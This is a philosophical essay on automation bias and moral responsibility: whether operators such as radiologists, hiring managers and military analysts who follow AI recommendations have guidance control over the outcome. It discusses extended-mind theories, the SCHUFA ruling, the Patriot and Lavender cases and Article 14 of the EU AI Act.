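When an operator makes one error, her good record is useful evidence on Vargas's test only if it includes wrong labels that she rejected. Years of agreeing with correct labels show very little. Sartorio's test might, oddly, excuse the best radiologist in the department for the one scan she didn't look at. Sartorio could avoid this result by treating the decision not to look as an action with its own causes. If the radiologist skipped the image partly because the patient's notes contained nothing alarming, that decision was sensitive to reasons.

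Two years of wrong labels are a fair sample of the circumstances that matter to Vargas, so an operator who accepted all of them probably lacked the capacity to do otherwise. Vincent's test also counts against her, but less decisively, because she had little opportunity to improve if nobody told her which cancers she had missed. In Bahner and colleagues' study, the students who had received only a warning would have looked much less capable than they were if the session had ended after the first fault the aid missed. Similarly, a hospital that doesn't tell radiologists which cancers they missed can't find out whether they would learn from them.

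An operator who has lost her skill is in one respect the easiest case for the original argument. She misses the signs with or without the label, so it no longer matters whether we hold the label present or absent. However, she doesn't fit the first premise, because she doesn't recognise the contrary reasons unaided. Her problem is no longer automation bias, even if automation bias led to it.

Vincent's test is hardest to apply to this radiologist. Over a 15-year career she may have responded to the evidence very well, but over the past six months she may have missed almost everything. Vincent has no firm view about how long a period the test should cover. Judging the radiologist by her whole career would credit her with an ability she no longer has, so if we want to know whether she controlled last week's discharge, we should give far more weight to the past six months.

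## When the recommender becomes part of the deciding mechanism

A radiologist's record is evidence about last week's discharge only if she made her earlier decisions in the same way. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concern other scenarios where the same kind of mechanism operates, so to apply them we need to know when two decisions come from the same kind of mechanism.

If we describe an operator's deciding mechanism down to every passing detail, it operates in hardly any other scenario. If we describe it only as "using her brain", nearly every reason she has ever recognised counts as evidence that she is receptive to reasons. When software recommends the decision, we also have to say whether the mechanism includes the software.

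### How Fischer and Ravizza tell mechanisms apart

In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza assume that each act has "an intuitively natural mechanism" (quoted in Taylor's master's thesis on the theory). The philosopher Michael Bratman later asked how they identify these mechanisms. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza admitted that they had no worked-out theory. They try to sort mechanisms in ways that seem natural and ask readers to check that they have been consistent.

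Fischer and Ravizza give the example of Judith, a peaceful person in whom scientists secretly implant a strong urge to hit her friend. She could still resist it if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, but nothing like that is at stake, and she attacks. Fischer and Ravizza think it is "tolerably clear" that reasoning with implanted inputs differs in kind from ordinary practical reasoning. But they don't require people to know everything about where their inputs come from or how their own minds work.

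By this standard, a radiologist who reads the word "benign" on her screen is still using ordinary practical reasoning. She may not know how the software produced the label, but she can see it and knows where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the mechanism as a narrower set of characteristics within the agent. So the natural reading of the theory places the software outside the mechanism, although Fischer and Ravizza weren't thinking about software when they wrote it.

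Neuroscience is unlikely to offer a better way to sort mechanisms. Taylor reports McKenna's argument that if we defined a mechanism by its detailed properties in the brain, we could not plausibly hold it fixed while imagining the person facing other reasons. Presumably, just noticing a new reason would change some of those properties.

### Choosing the mechanism to suit the verdict

Critics complain that Fischer and Ravizza can pick whichever description of a mechanism gives the answer they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates this with their example of Brown, who is addicted to a highly pleasurable drug called Plezu. Brown would resist the drug only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. It seems natural to say that his usual mechanism reacts to strong reasons but not to weak ones. Fischer and Ravizza say that the extra energy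 activates a different mechanism. This description protects their claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, because a mechanism that reacted only to strong reasons would be a counterexample. McKenna objects that nothing in the example favours their description.

A radiologist might sign the AI's labels all afternoon until a large mass eating into a rib jolts her into studying the scan. If one mechanism was at work throughout, it responds to strong evidence. If she switched from signing to reading, the habit of signing may not respond to anything on the scan, and it produced the discharge she signed ten minutes earlier. The single-mechanism description may fit better, because she must have been looking at the scans closely enough to notice the mass, but the theory itself doesn't tell us to choose it.

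Another philosopher, Ishtiyaque Haji, holds fixed the desire that leads directly to the action, the motives that give this desire its strength, and the person's scheme of values. For the radiologist, these might include her wish to clear the list before six o'clock and how much she values catching cancers. This makes it easier to say when the mechanism has changed. It also excludes the software from the mechanism by definition, however she works with it, because the desires and values are hers alone.

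Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking whether "the agent as he actually was" would have responded to other reasons. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, called this a subtle idea but worried that the same difficulty would return, since we would have to say which features made him that agent. The radiologist as she actually was might be described as someone who reads scans well, or as someone who has the AI's recommendation of "benign" in front of her.

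### Two descriptions of the nodule decision

On the operator-only description, the mechanism is whatever happens in the radiologist between opening the case and signing the discharge letter. The scan, the patient's notes and the label are all inputs. A wrong label is then like bad advice from a colleague, and we ask whether she could have recognised the evidence against it.

On the combined description, the mechanism begins when the software analyses the scan and ends when the radiologist signs. The software's label is a step within it, like a first impression she forms herself. A wrong label is therefore an error within the mechanism, like misreading a word, and the moderate standard allows some errors.

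The choice of description could matter a great deal in a dispute over the discharge. A hospital that wanted to show its process was sound would describe the software and its radiologists together, and could point to the cancers they had caught. A critic who wanted to show that the radiologist had lost control would describe only what she did. Both would be describing the same events, so we need a reason to prefer one description, and that reason can't depend on the verdict.

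Several criteria might determine when a recommender becomes part of the deciding mechanism. To compare them, suppose that two radiologists use the same software. Ines studies every scan and the patient's notes before she accepts or rejects the software's label, while Nora signs whatever label appears.

### Otto and his notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto has mild dementia and keeps important information in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and sets off. According to Clowes, Smart and Heersmink in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, what matters is that the notebook is easily available and that Otto trusts it, relies on it and automatically endorses what he reads there.

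Nora's software meets these conditions. It is always on her screen, she trusts it, and she accepts its labels without scrutiny. Ines has the same software just as readily available, but she doesn't endorse its labels automatically, so for her it remains an outside source.

This result is awkward because automatic endorsement is very close to automation bias. The less Nora checks, the stronger the case for treating the software as part of her mind. That could also affect whom we blame. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruiter who relies in this way on an AI system that turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. They think the developer seems responsible for the biased decisions if the system is a mere tool, but that the decisions seem to be Janet's if it is part of her mind.

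But Nora doesn't fit the example of Otto perfectly. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) includes Clark and Chalmers's further condition that the person must have endorsed the information in the past. Otto wrote the address in his notebook himself. Nora had never considered whether this patient's nodule was benign until the label appeared, although she may once have decided that the software was generally reliable.

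Heersmink also thinks looking for a single threshold is a mistake. On his view, an object can be more or less integrated into someone's thinking, depending on factors such as how much information passes between them, how long she has used it, how much she trusts it and how much it has changed the way she thinks. Nora trusts the software a lot, but she takes only one word from it and gives it no information in return. Ines might use it to measure a nodule again, compare the result with last year's scan and then question the label. In some respects, she is more closely integrated with the software than Nora is.

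She resembles Anna, an architect in Clowes and colleagues' chapter who develops her designs with drawing software and deserves much of the credit for controlling how she and the software work together. If such close collaboration makes a person and a tool into one combined mechanism, careful operators are more likely than careless ones to form such a mechanism with a recommender.

### A tool or a second reader

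José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold distinguish a person whose abilities a machine extends from a person and a machine that act together. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) explain Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, in which A[E] is a single agent, a person A with an extender E, and A+E is a collective agent. Using an extender isn't collaboration, because the extender is not autonomous.

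Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on and doesn't question its instructions when all seems well. She gets around the city very competently with it and could hardly do so without it. They contrast extenders with autonomous systems such as delivery robots.

The nodule software is hard to classify. It can't discharge anyone, which makes it look like an extender. But it produces a complete assessment of every scan on its own, before a radiologist has opened it, and Otto's notebook does nothing comparable. Ines uses the software much as she would use a second reader, by forming her own view and comparing the two. That looks more like A+E, except that the software may not be enough of an agent to be a partner. Heersmink argues that artefacts aren't agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

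Nora's case looks more like A[E], but the software, as the extender, does nearly all of the assessment and she adds only a signature. It is odd to say that the software extends her judgement of the nodule when she isn't exercising any.

Telakivi and colleagues describe a similar oddity in how we judge other devices. Riku, who can't read other people's emotions, wears a helmet that detects them and learns to take them into account. Reko uses an app that plans his day and eventually feels that he is no longer in charge of his choices. It seems natural to count the helmet as part of a more capable moral agent, but to see the app as something outside Reko that suppresses his agency. They suggest this is because moral agency depends on certain capacities, and whatever helps to supply those capacities belongs to the agent.

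Applying this to the radiologists reverses the result we got from Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The software is part of Ines's deciding mechanism, because it shows her nodules she might have missed and she then judges them for herself. It is not part of Nora's, because it has replaced her judgement.

This may be a sensible way to think about agency, but it can't tell us which mechanism to test for guidance control. To decide whether the software was part of the mechanism, we would first have to know whether it helped or harmed Nora's ability to respond to reasons, and that ability is what we were trying to assess. Telakivi and colleagues offer a way to separate the questions by pointing out that a device could be part of how someone thinks without being part of the agent. The software might then be part of the process that produces Nora's decisions, even though Nora is the only agent.

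### Whether the evidence still makes a difference

We can also set aside what belongs to whose mind and look at what the decisions depend on. An operator's own examination of the evidence adds nothing to her decisions if:

P(decision | recommendation, evidence) = P(decision | recommendation)

In words, once we know what the software recommended, learning what was on the scan doesn't help us predict what she will do.

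Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines and Nora each read 1,000 nodule scans, half with spiculated edges and half with smooth ones. The software calls 450 of the 500 spiculated nodules suspicious and 450 of the 500 smooth ones benign.

| Label | Edges of the nodule | Number of scans | Ines orders follow-up | Nora orders follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Smooth | 450 | 5% | 2% |
| Benign | Spiculated | 50 | 70% | 2% |
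| Suspicious | Smooth | 50 | 60% | 98% |
| Suspicious | Spiculated | 450 | 99% | 98% |

When the label is "benign", Nora orders follow-up for 2% of patients whatever the edges look like, perhaps because she sometimes clicks on the wrong box. The two sides of the equation are equal for her. Ines orders follow-up for 70% of the spiculated nodules with that label, but her average for all 500 nodules labelled benign is:

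(450 × 5% + 50 × 70%) / 500 = 11.5%

Since 70% is far from 11.5%, the equation is false of Ines.

If we ignored the labels, Nora would look attentive. She orders follow-up for 88.4% of the spiculated nodules and only 11.6% of the smooth ones. Ines's figures, 96.1% and 10.5%, are not dramatically better. Nora's decisions vary with the scans because the labels do. We have to mention the software to explain why she is so often right, and this is the best argument for including it in the mechanism.

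The argument is limited, though, because the equation also holds for a family doctor who prescribes according to a laboratory's blood-sugar result, since she can't see the sugar in the blood herself. Few people would say the laboratory had become part of her mind or that she had stopped responding to reasons. For automation bias, the equation matters only when it covers evidence the operator could have checked. It also holds for someone who accepts every label for good reason.

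We would also need to test a wide range of evidence, because Nora ignores spiculated edges but might still react to a mass invading a rib. The equation concerns decisions, so it can also hold for a doctor who recognises the evidence but follows the AI's recommendation out of fear for her career. To test that doctor's receptivity, researchers would have to replace her decisions in the equation with what she recognised.

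Existing experiments rarely allow this calculation for individuals. In Manzey and colleagues' first spacecraft experiment, for example, each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

### Whether the operator can stop relying on the software

Suppose the hospital announces that the software has been misreading scans from one machine. Ines has little to change. Nora might start studying the scans from that machine or carry on signing.

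If she starts studying the scans, her own reasoning controlled her reliance on the software, even while she wasn't examining them. If she keeps signing without studying them, it is much harder to find anything in her that controls when the software decides.

She might fail to stop because she reads the announcement and doesn't see what it has to do with her. Or she might see that she ought to stop but no longer read scans well enough to manage on her own. Telakivi and colleagues worry about the second possibility. They think it is important that people can opt out of such technology, but warn that it can be addictive, that skills may decline, and that society may come to depend on a device so heavily that it is hard to avoid. Their taxi driver couldn't do her job without her app, even though she could switch it off at any moment.

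Most of the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment recovered quickly after the aid first failed, but a radiologist who has signed labels for five years might find that much harder.

An operator's ability to stop relying on the software doesn't show that it was never part of the mechanism. If Otto learned that someone had tampered with his notebook, he would presumably stop trusting it, but that wouldn't prove that it had been outside his mind all along. Someone who has forgotten three appointments in a week may likewise stop trusting their own memory and start writing appointments down.

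Still, this is probably the most useful of the four criteria for deciding how to describe an operator's mechanism. If Nora would go back to reading scans when she had reason to, we can describe her mechanism as a policy of following the software, with the labels as inputs. The combined description becomes more attractive as she loses control over that policy, because the software then determines more of what her judgement would otherwise determine.

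If only an announcement that came a week later would have made Nora stop, her ability to stop gives us little reason to say that she controlled the discharge. To support that claim, something available before she signed, such as an obviously blurred scan, would have had to prompt her to stop.

### Who recognises the reason

Nora can look quite good when we assess her and the software together. With the software, she orders follow-up for 88.4% of spiculated nodules. Suppose she would order it for 75% without the software. Then she and the software together track the reasons for follow-up better than she does alone.

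But receptivity also requires the agent to recognise those reasons, and Nora hasn't looked at the edges of any of these nodules. If she is the agent, it is unclear how the software's success could show that she recognises anything.

One way around this is to treat the labels as reasons. When the software marks a nodule as suspicious, the label is good evidence that the patient needs another scan, and Nora recognises this. She can therefore recognise a sufficient reason in many scenarios, and those scenarios form an understandable pattern.

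This works only if the software passes the reason on. When it wrongly labels a spiculated nodule benign, the reason for follow-up is on the scan, but Nora can learn of it only through the software. Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement, receptivity to the actual reason, distinguishes two such cases. If the software missed the spikes because of random noise in the image, there is a nearby scenario in which it detects the same spikes and alerts her. If it always misses spikes on nodules beside the heart, there is no such scenario, and neither she nor the software is receptive to that reason.

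Someone who favours the combined description might reply that recognition doesn't have to happen in one place. Heersmink describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's example of distributed knowledge. Person A knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Person B knows that the car isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has taken it, but together they have all the information needed to know that she has.

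Similarly, the software might detect the spikes without any information about the patient's smoking, while the radiologist knows about the smoking but hasn't seen the spikes. Together, these facts make a strong case for follow-up. If recognition can be spread in this way, a combined mechanism could recognise a reason that neither recognises alone.

However, A and B can't do anything about Jill until one of them talks to the other. Once A hears that the garage is empty, A knows where the car is, so we no longer need to attribute the knowledge to the pair. Similarly, if the software reports the spikes and the radiologist combines them with the smoking history, she recognises the reason herself. If nobody combines the two facts, the patient goes home without anyone recognising that he needed another scan.

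Otto's case helps less than it might seem to. The address may have been in his extended mind all along, but when he sets off for the museum, he has just read it and believes it, whereas Nora never forms such a belief about the spikes.

Heersmink reports a related view from the philosopher of science Ronald Giere, who thinks humans are the only source of agency in such systems. If Giere is right, there is no combined agent to do the recognising. Heersmink partly disagrees, because he thinks Otto and his notebook form an extended agent when Otto uses the notebook so fluently to carry out his own intentions. But he doesn't count a scientific laboratory as one agent if nobody's intentions control it as a whole. A radiology department, where a manager chose the software and the vendor sets its thresholds, may be more like the laboratory.

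Spread recognition has another strange consequence. Suppose the vendor installs an update on Monday night that makes the software much worse at detecting spikes. On Tuesday, Nora signs labels exactly as she did the day before. If the software's recognition counts as hers, she may have been receptive to reasons on Monday and not on Tuesday, although she hasn't changed and doesn't know that the software has.

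A defender could point out that the same is true of someone who needs glasses. If a child swaps that person's glasses for a weaker pair, the wearer will recognise fewer reasons through no fault of her own. The comparison is only partly fair, because the right glasses let the wearer see the evidence for herself, while even the best version of the software gives Nora only a label.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid the difficulty because their tracking condition applies to the whole system and doesn't require the operator to recognise each reason. That seems a reasonable condition for a hospital deciding whether to use the software. Even if the system meets it, Nora may not meet Fischer and Ravizza's condition, which concerns whether a particular person controlled what she did.

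Babushkina (2025), in *Ai, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, demands more of the person, arguing that taking a responsible stance towards decisions made with AI involves an obligation to evaluate the reasons for acting. Nora doesn't do this. But people can fail to meet an obligation they have the capacity to meet, so her failure doesn't settle whether she could have recognised the spikes. To answer that, we have to return to the operator-only description and ask what she would have noticed. A further problem is whether a combined mechanism could also be her own, as guidance control requires.

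### When a credit score counts as the decision

Courts have faced a similar question about where a decision takes place. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice, concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. Banks use its scores when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. If only the bank made the decision, SCHUFA could argue that it had just supplied a score.

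The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that this extends Article 22 to companies that generate scores for others to use. The Court also read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

The Court relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, that court found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court of Justice also saw a risk of circumventing Article 22 if the score were only a preparatory step and the bank alone made the decision. Under the GDPR, people subject to automated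 decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, and they could lose that protection if neither company's part in the process counted as an automated decision.

The judgment interprets Article 22 as it stood in December 2023. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

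The ruling is a useful parallel because the Court considered what the outcome depended on, not just who had formal authority. The equivalent in Nora's department would be that the software had effectively made the decision by the time she signed. But the Court found a decision at an earlier stage, in the work of SCHUFA, a separate company. It did not say that SCHUFA and the bank formed a single mechanism.

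The standard is also less demanding than the equation about evidence. Suppose two in every 100 applicants with low scores have strong evidence in their favour that the score leaves out. A loan officer who finds and approves exactly those two will refuse almost all applicants with low scores, even though she responds to the evidence perfectly.

Ines could be in the same position. In the table, she discharges 88.5% of the patients whose nodules the software labels benign. If five of those 500 nodules were spiculated instead of 50, the figure would rise to about 94%, even though she would be reading the scans just as carefully. A rule modelled on the SCHUFA judgment might therefore treat the label as the decision in both her department and Nora's. That may be reasonable for a law meant to protect patients or borrowers, since most of them will get the outcome the software indicates, however carefully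 someone reads their file.

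## Who owns the mechanism and who answers for the decision

Treating the label as the decision might protect Nora's patients, but it doesn't settle whether she is to blame when someone with cancer is sent home on the software's recommendation. She signed the discharge letter, though she might say the software had already decided. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she had guidance control only if the mechanism that produced the discharge was her own.

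### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership condition, as Vincent explains, to deal with cases of manipulation. If scientists secretly gave you a new way of making decisions, it might respond very well to reasons and still not be yours. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which has three parts:

- They see themselves as the source of their behaviour, because their choices make a difference to what happens.
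- They see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame for what they do by this mechanism.
- They base both beliefs on suitable evidence.

People usually acquire these beliefs as they grow up. A girl who breaks a window learns that her throw broke it and that the neighbour is entitled to be angry. She doesn't have to learn this again for every decision, because taking responsibility for a kind of mechanism covers later occasions when it operates.

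The condition is controversial because it makes responsibility depend partly on how people see themselves. Critics have argued that someone can be responsible without forming these beliefs in the way the theory requires.

An operator can probably own a habit of deferring. Nora knows that her signature sends patients home, and if she adopted the habit after seeing how accurate the software was, she may well accept that she can fairly be blamed. It is harder to say that she owns the habit if she sincerely regards signing as a formality. In Skitka's simulator, students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. If that feeling meant they didn't own their mechanism, it would excuse them for errors it may have helped cause.

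Fischer and Ravizza could avoid this result by describing the mechanism more broadly. Nora has relied on other people's advice all her life and has long accepted blame for trusting the wrong person. If following the software is a form of taking advice, she already owns the mechanism, whatever she thinks about her signature. But then ownership depends on how we describe the mechanism, and the theory doesn't specify how to do that.

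Her employer also influences what she can reasonably believe. If the hospital tells its radiologists that the software decides and they sign only for the records, Nora has some evidence that she isn't a fair target for blame. Her patients may not have been told this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that organisations and the people affected by their decisions may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch any anomaly. Nora could then be relying on the software to catch errors that everyone else expects her to catch.

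### Owning what you cannot inspect

Suppose Nora and the software do form a combined mechanism. She can't inspect the software's workings, but she can't inspect her own brain either, so opacity alone doesn't prevent her from owning the mechanism.

A bigger difficulty is that other people control part of the mechanism. Nora has decades of evidence about when her judgement goes wrong, such as at the end of a long shift. But the vendor can replace the software overnight, and what she learned about the old version may not apply to the new one. She can own her policy of using the software, including the risk of a bad update if she knows updates happen. It is much less plausible that she owns whatever the vendor's engineers put into the software.

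Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of the ownership condition requires someone to understand what the system can do and to appreciate their own responsibility for it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether that person needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. The framework is deliberately vague about this so that designers can adapt it to different settings. For Nora, knowing where the software tends to fail would be far more useful than knowing how its neural network works, because she would then know when to study a scan herself.

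The person must also be able to act on what they understand. Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a test driver on board. To meet the condition, a company has to train the test driver for the role and design the car so that intervening is feasible, as well as name the driver as the responsible person.

Jovchevski and colleagues ask for something more demanding, which they call "deliberative ownership". They argue that operators in high-stakes work have a duty to justify each decision by the reasons that bear on the case. An operator who saw evidence against the recommendation can't fulfill that duty just by saying that the system is usually right. She may still follow the recommendation, provided she has critically reflected on the decision and endorses it.

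Nora could own her mechanism in Fischer and Ravizza's sense without having deliberative ownership of any discharge she signs. We could then blame her for not deliberating, because the habit that kept her from doing so was her own. But where always deferring to the AI would give more accurate results, requiring her to deliberate would leave some patients worse off.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

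Fischer and Ravizza use "tracing" to mean something different from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition of the same name. Vincent gives the typical example of someone who gets drunk and then does something wrong. The drunk person may have been unable to respond to reasons by then, but we can trace his responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Suppose that after five years of signing labels, Nora can no longer recognise spiculated edges at all. She may lack guidance control of today's discharge, but she could still answer for an earlier choice, such as deciding to stop reading scans or ignoring an offer of retraining.

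Vargas objected in 2005 that people often couldn't have foreseen the later harm when they made the earlier choice. In one of his examples, Jeff sets out as a teenager to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off his employees with a callousness that now comes naturally to him. We want to blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini replied that Jeff needed to foresee only that he would treat people badly, not which people or how.

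On that reply, it is enough if Nora could have foreseen that she would eventually miss something she would once have caught. She didn't have to foresee this patient's cancer. A radiologist who starts using such software today would have a weaker excuse than one who started ten years ago, because she has heard far more about the loss of skills.

There may also be no single choice to trace the harm to. Suppose Nora begins by studying every scan and each month studies one percentage point fewer. After five years she studies only 40% of them, though she never decided to cut back. Even if she did choose to rely on the software at the start, she may have been right to, because it was more accurate than she was. Tracing requires a choice before the harm for which she was to blame. The best candidate might be one she made after she began relying on the software, such as carrying on when she noticed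 that she was struggling without the labels.

### Herbert and the biased hiring system

Ignorance may excuse even an operator who has guidance control. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with Herbert, a human resources manager. He rejects a job applicant, April, because his company's hiring system recommends it. The system does so because it is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, so Herbert reasonably believes it has no such bias.

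Baum and colleagues argue that people are responsible for an action under a given description only if they are in a position to know that the description applies. If you turn on a light and a freak fault electrocutes your neighbour, you may be responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. He isn't to blame for his ignorance either.

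An explanation could put him in a position to know. If the system listed April's university, hobbies and postcode as the main factors, Herbert might realise that the university was a historically Black college and that she lived in a mainly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system had rated similar applicants. Baum and colleagues favour explanations of this kind, which give the considerations behind the recommendation, much as a colleague would. If those considerations are bad reasons, the explanation helps Herbert spot the mistake.

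In a harder version of the case, Herbert has judged April to be one of the three best applicants. She has good grades from Yale, relevant experience and a foreign language. The system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think that either choice would be arbitrary and that he would not be directly responsible for it.

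They accept that Herbert could sometimes rely on track records instead of explanations, but note that his record and the system's may be equally good, or hard to establish. Records are especially hard to establish in hiring, since a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. A radiologist often finds out from a biopsy whether she or the software was right, so she needs explanations less than Herbert does to decide when to defer.

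Baum and colleagues also suggest that Herbert's ability to recognise reasons may be impaired, because he can't see the reasons behind the recommendation. But as Warmke's example of gold behind the drywall shows, someone can miss a hidden reason and still be receptive to reasons. Herbert would presumably notice a forged degree certificate. More plausibly, he has guidance control of the rejection but doesn't know what is wrong with it.

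In the original version, Herbert doesn't show automation bias, because he has no accessible evidence against the recommendation. Once the postcode is on his screen, he has such evidence. If he then ignores it, the explanation makes him easier to blame but doesn't help April. Since explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, a company could add them to its software and shift blame onto its managers without hiring more fairly.

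### Why not blame the developers?

Baum and colleagues want someone to be responsible for decisions like this, partly because the prospect of blame encourages care. They also think April is owed something. If nobody were responsible, she would be in the same moral position as someone harmed by a natural disaster, even though many people helped set up the system that harmed her.

Baum and colleagues doubt that we can usually blame the obvious candidates, the developers and the company, for a particular rejection. Many people contribute to such a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this error. The system may even be the least biased one anyone could have built.

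It would be unfair to solve this problem by blaming Herbert regardless, and Baum and colleagues don't propose that. But he might be responsible in a weaker sense. Kozlovski, who also discusses Herbert, distinguishes three senses of responsibility:

- **Accountability:** it is appropriate to blame or praise the person.
- **Answerability:** the person is the one in a position to explain or justify the decision.
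- **Attributability:** the decision reflects the person's own values.

Herbert may not be accountable for the discrimination, and following an accredited system doesn't show that he holds discriminatory values. April can still reasonably ask him why he rejected her. If he can only say that the system recommended it, he can explain his own part in the decision but not the part that matters most to her.

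### Grounds for objecting and the authority to object

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that an operator with too little information to assess a recommendation may not know when to intervene, and that if she doesn't, we can't appropriately hold her responsible for that decision. Operators may need authority as well as information. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman designed their 2025 framework for defeaters to improve both knowledge and authority, so that operators can contest the system's recommendations.

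Suppose Herbert sees the postcode in the explanation and has grounds to object, but needs a director's permission to overrule the system. The EDPS's report, also hosted by Spain's data-protection agency, the AEPD (2025), lists as a common mistaken assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Even when operators have formal authority, it can be hard to use. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when operators must justify every departure from a recommendation at length, the recommendation becomes the default and operators have to defend their own judgement against it.

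A lack of authority doesn't automatically excuse an operator. If the director would have rejected April whatever Herbert said, Herbert is like Fischer's driver with faulty steering and may still have guidance control of what he did. Herbert has a good excuse if he went along with the system because he knew objecting was hopeless. If he never considered objecting, his lack of authority played no part in what he did, and Fischer would regard it as irrelevant.

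Organisations can avoid some of these problems by changing what they use AI for. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, advises against systems that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. He thinks people can use even opaque systems in high-risk decisions if they can still explain the decision. For instance, Herbert could assess every applicant himself and use software only to find experience he had overlooked in their CVs. He could then give April his own reasons.

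### Patriot: what the crews knew

Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings, present the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as examples of automation bias, because the operators followed the system even though they had noticed faulty displays.

That interpretation depends on details missing from their short account, such as which crew had noticed the faulty displays and how long before firing. If a display had been wrong all week, the operators would have had a reason to distrust the system before any aircraft appeared, but if they noticed the fault only seconds before firing, they might not have had time to work out what it meant.

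The British military's inquiry into the loss of the British Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and that the system's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. A crew that believes a missile is coming has a strong reason not to wait, so it is doubtful that they knew enough to have sufficient reason to hold fire. If they did, they may have shown automation bias. Even then, those who trained them to recognise threats but not the system's mistakes would share the responsibility.

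### Lavender: approvals in seconds

The facts about Lavender are more disputed. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military used Lavender to generate lists of potential human targets in Gaza, and that analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in only a few seconds. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

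Some commentators have called the reported approvals automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to check the targets or act on what they found. Evidence doesn't count as accessible to an analyst who has no time to read it. Jovchevski and colleagues would instead call the resulting killings wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

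A quick approval doesn't by itself show which description is right. An analyst who could have spent half an hour checking the list but trusted it instead may have shown weak automation bias. Another who had to clear the whole list before a deadline may have known that it contained errors.

In the second case, much of the responsibility moves to whoever set the deadline. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a target and an analyst has to approve 60 in an hour. He can check at most six, so the commander who sets that pace has in effect decided that at least 54 will go unchecked, however conscientious the analyst is.

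Responsibility is also easier to trace to this commander than to the developers of Herbert's hiring system. He only has to know that the list probably contains errors and that nobody will have time to find them. He doesn't need to predict which targets are wrong, so Vargas's objection has little force here.

The analyst may still have to answer for carrying on if he knew that he was approving killings that nobody had checked. In that case, he recognised a reason to stop but didn't act on it, perhaps because he was under orders, which is a very different failure from trusting a machine too much.

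Baum and colleagues accept that in a few cases where a person has no time to take over, it may be best to let a machine act and leave nobody directly responsible. Their example is self-driving cars that are clearly safer than human drivers. They reject this argument for lethal autonomous weapons because the stakes are too high. A person who has only a few seconds to approve each target can be blamed for the decision but can exercise hardly any judgement.

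### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems, but it requires human oversight of civilian systems it classes as high-risk. The research programme AlgoSoc summarises the purpose of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after the Act's other safeguards.

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act names automation bias. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no others, and they found no clear explanation in its legislative history for why it names this one.

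The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. AIhub reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028.

The Act doesn't specify how providers must make people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that many will just add a notice about it to their instructions. They argue that this isn't enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports them, since most of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still didn't catch the first fault it missed.

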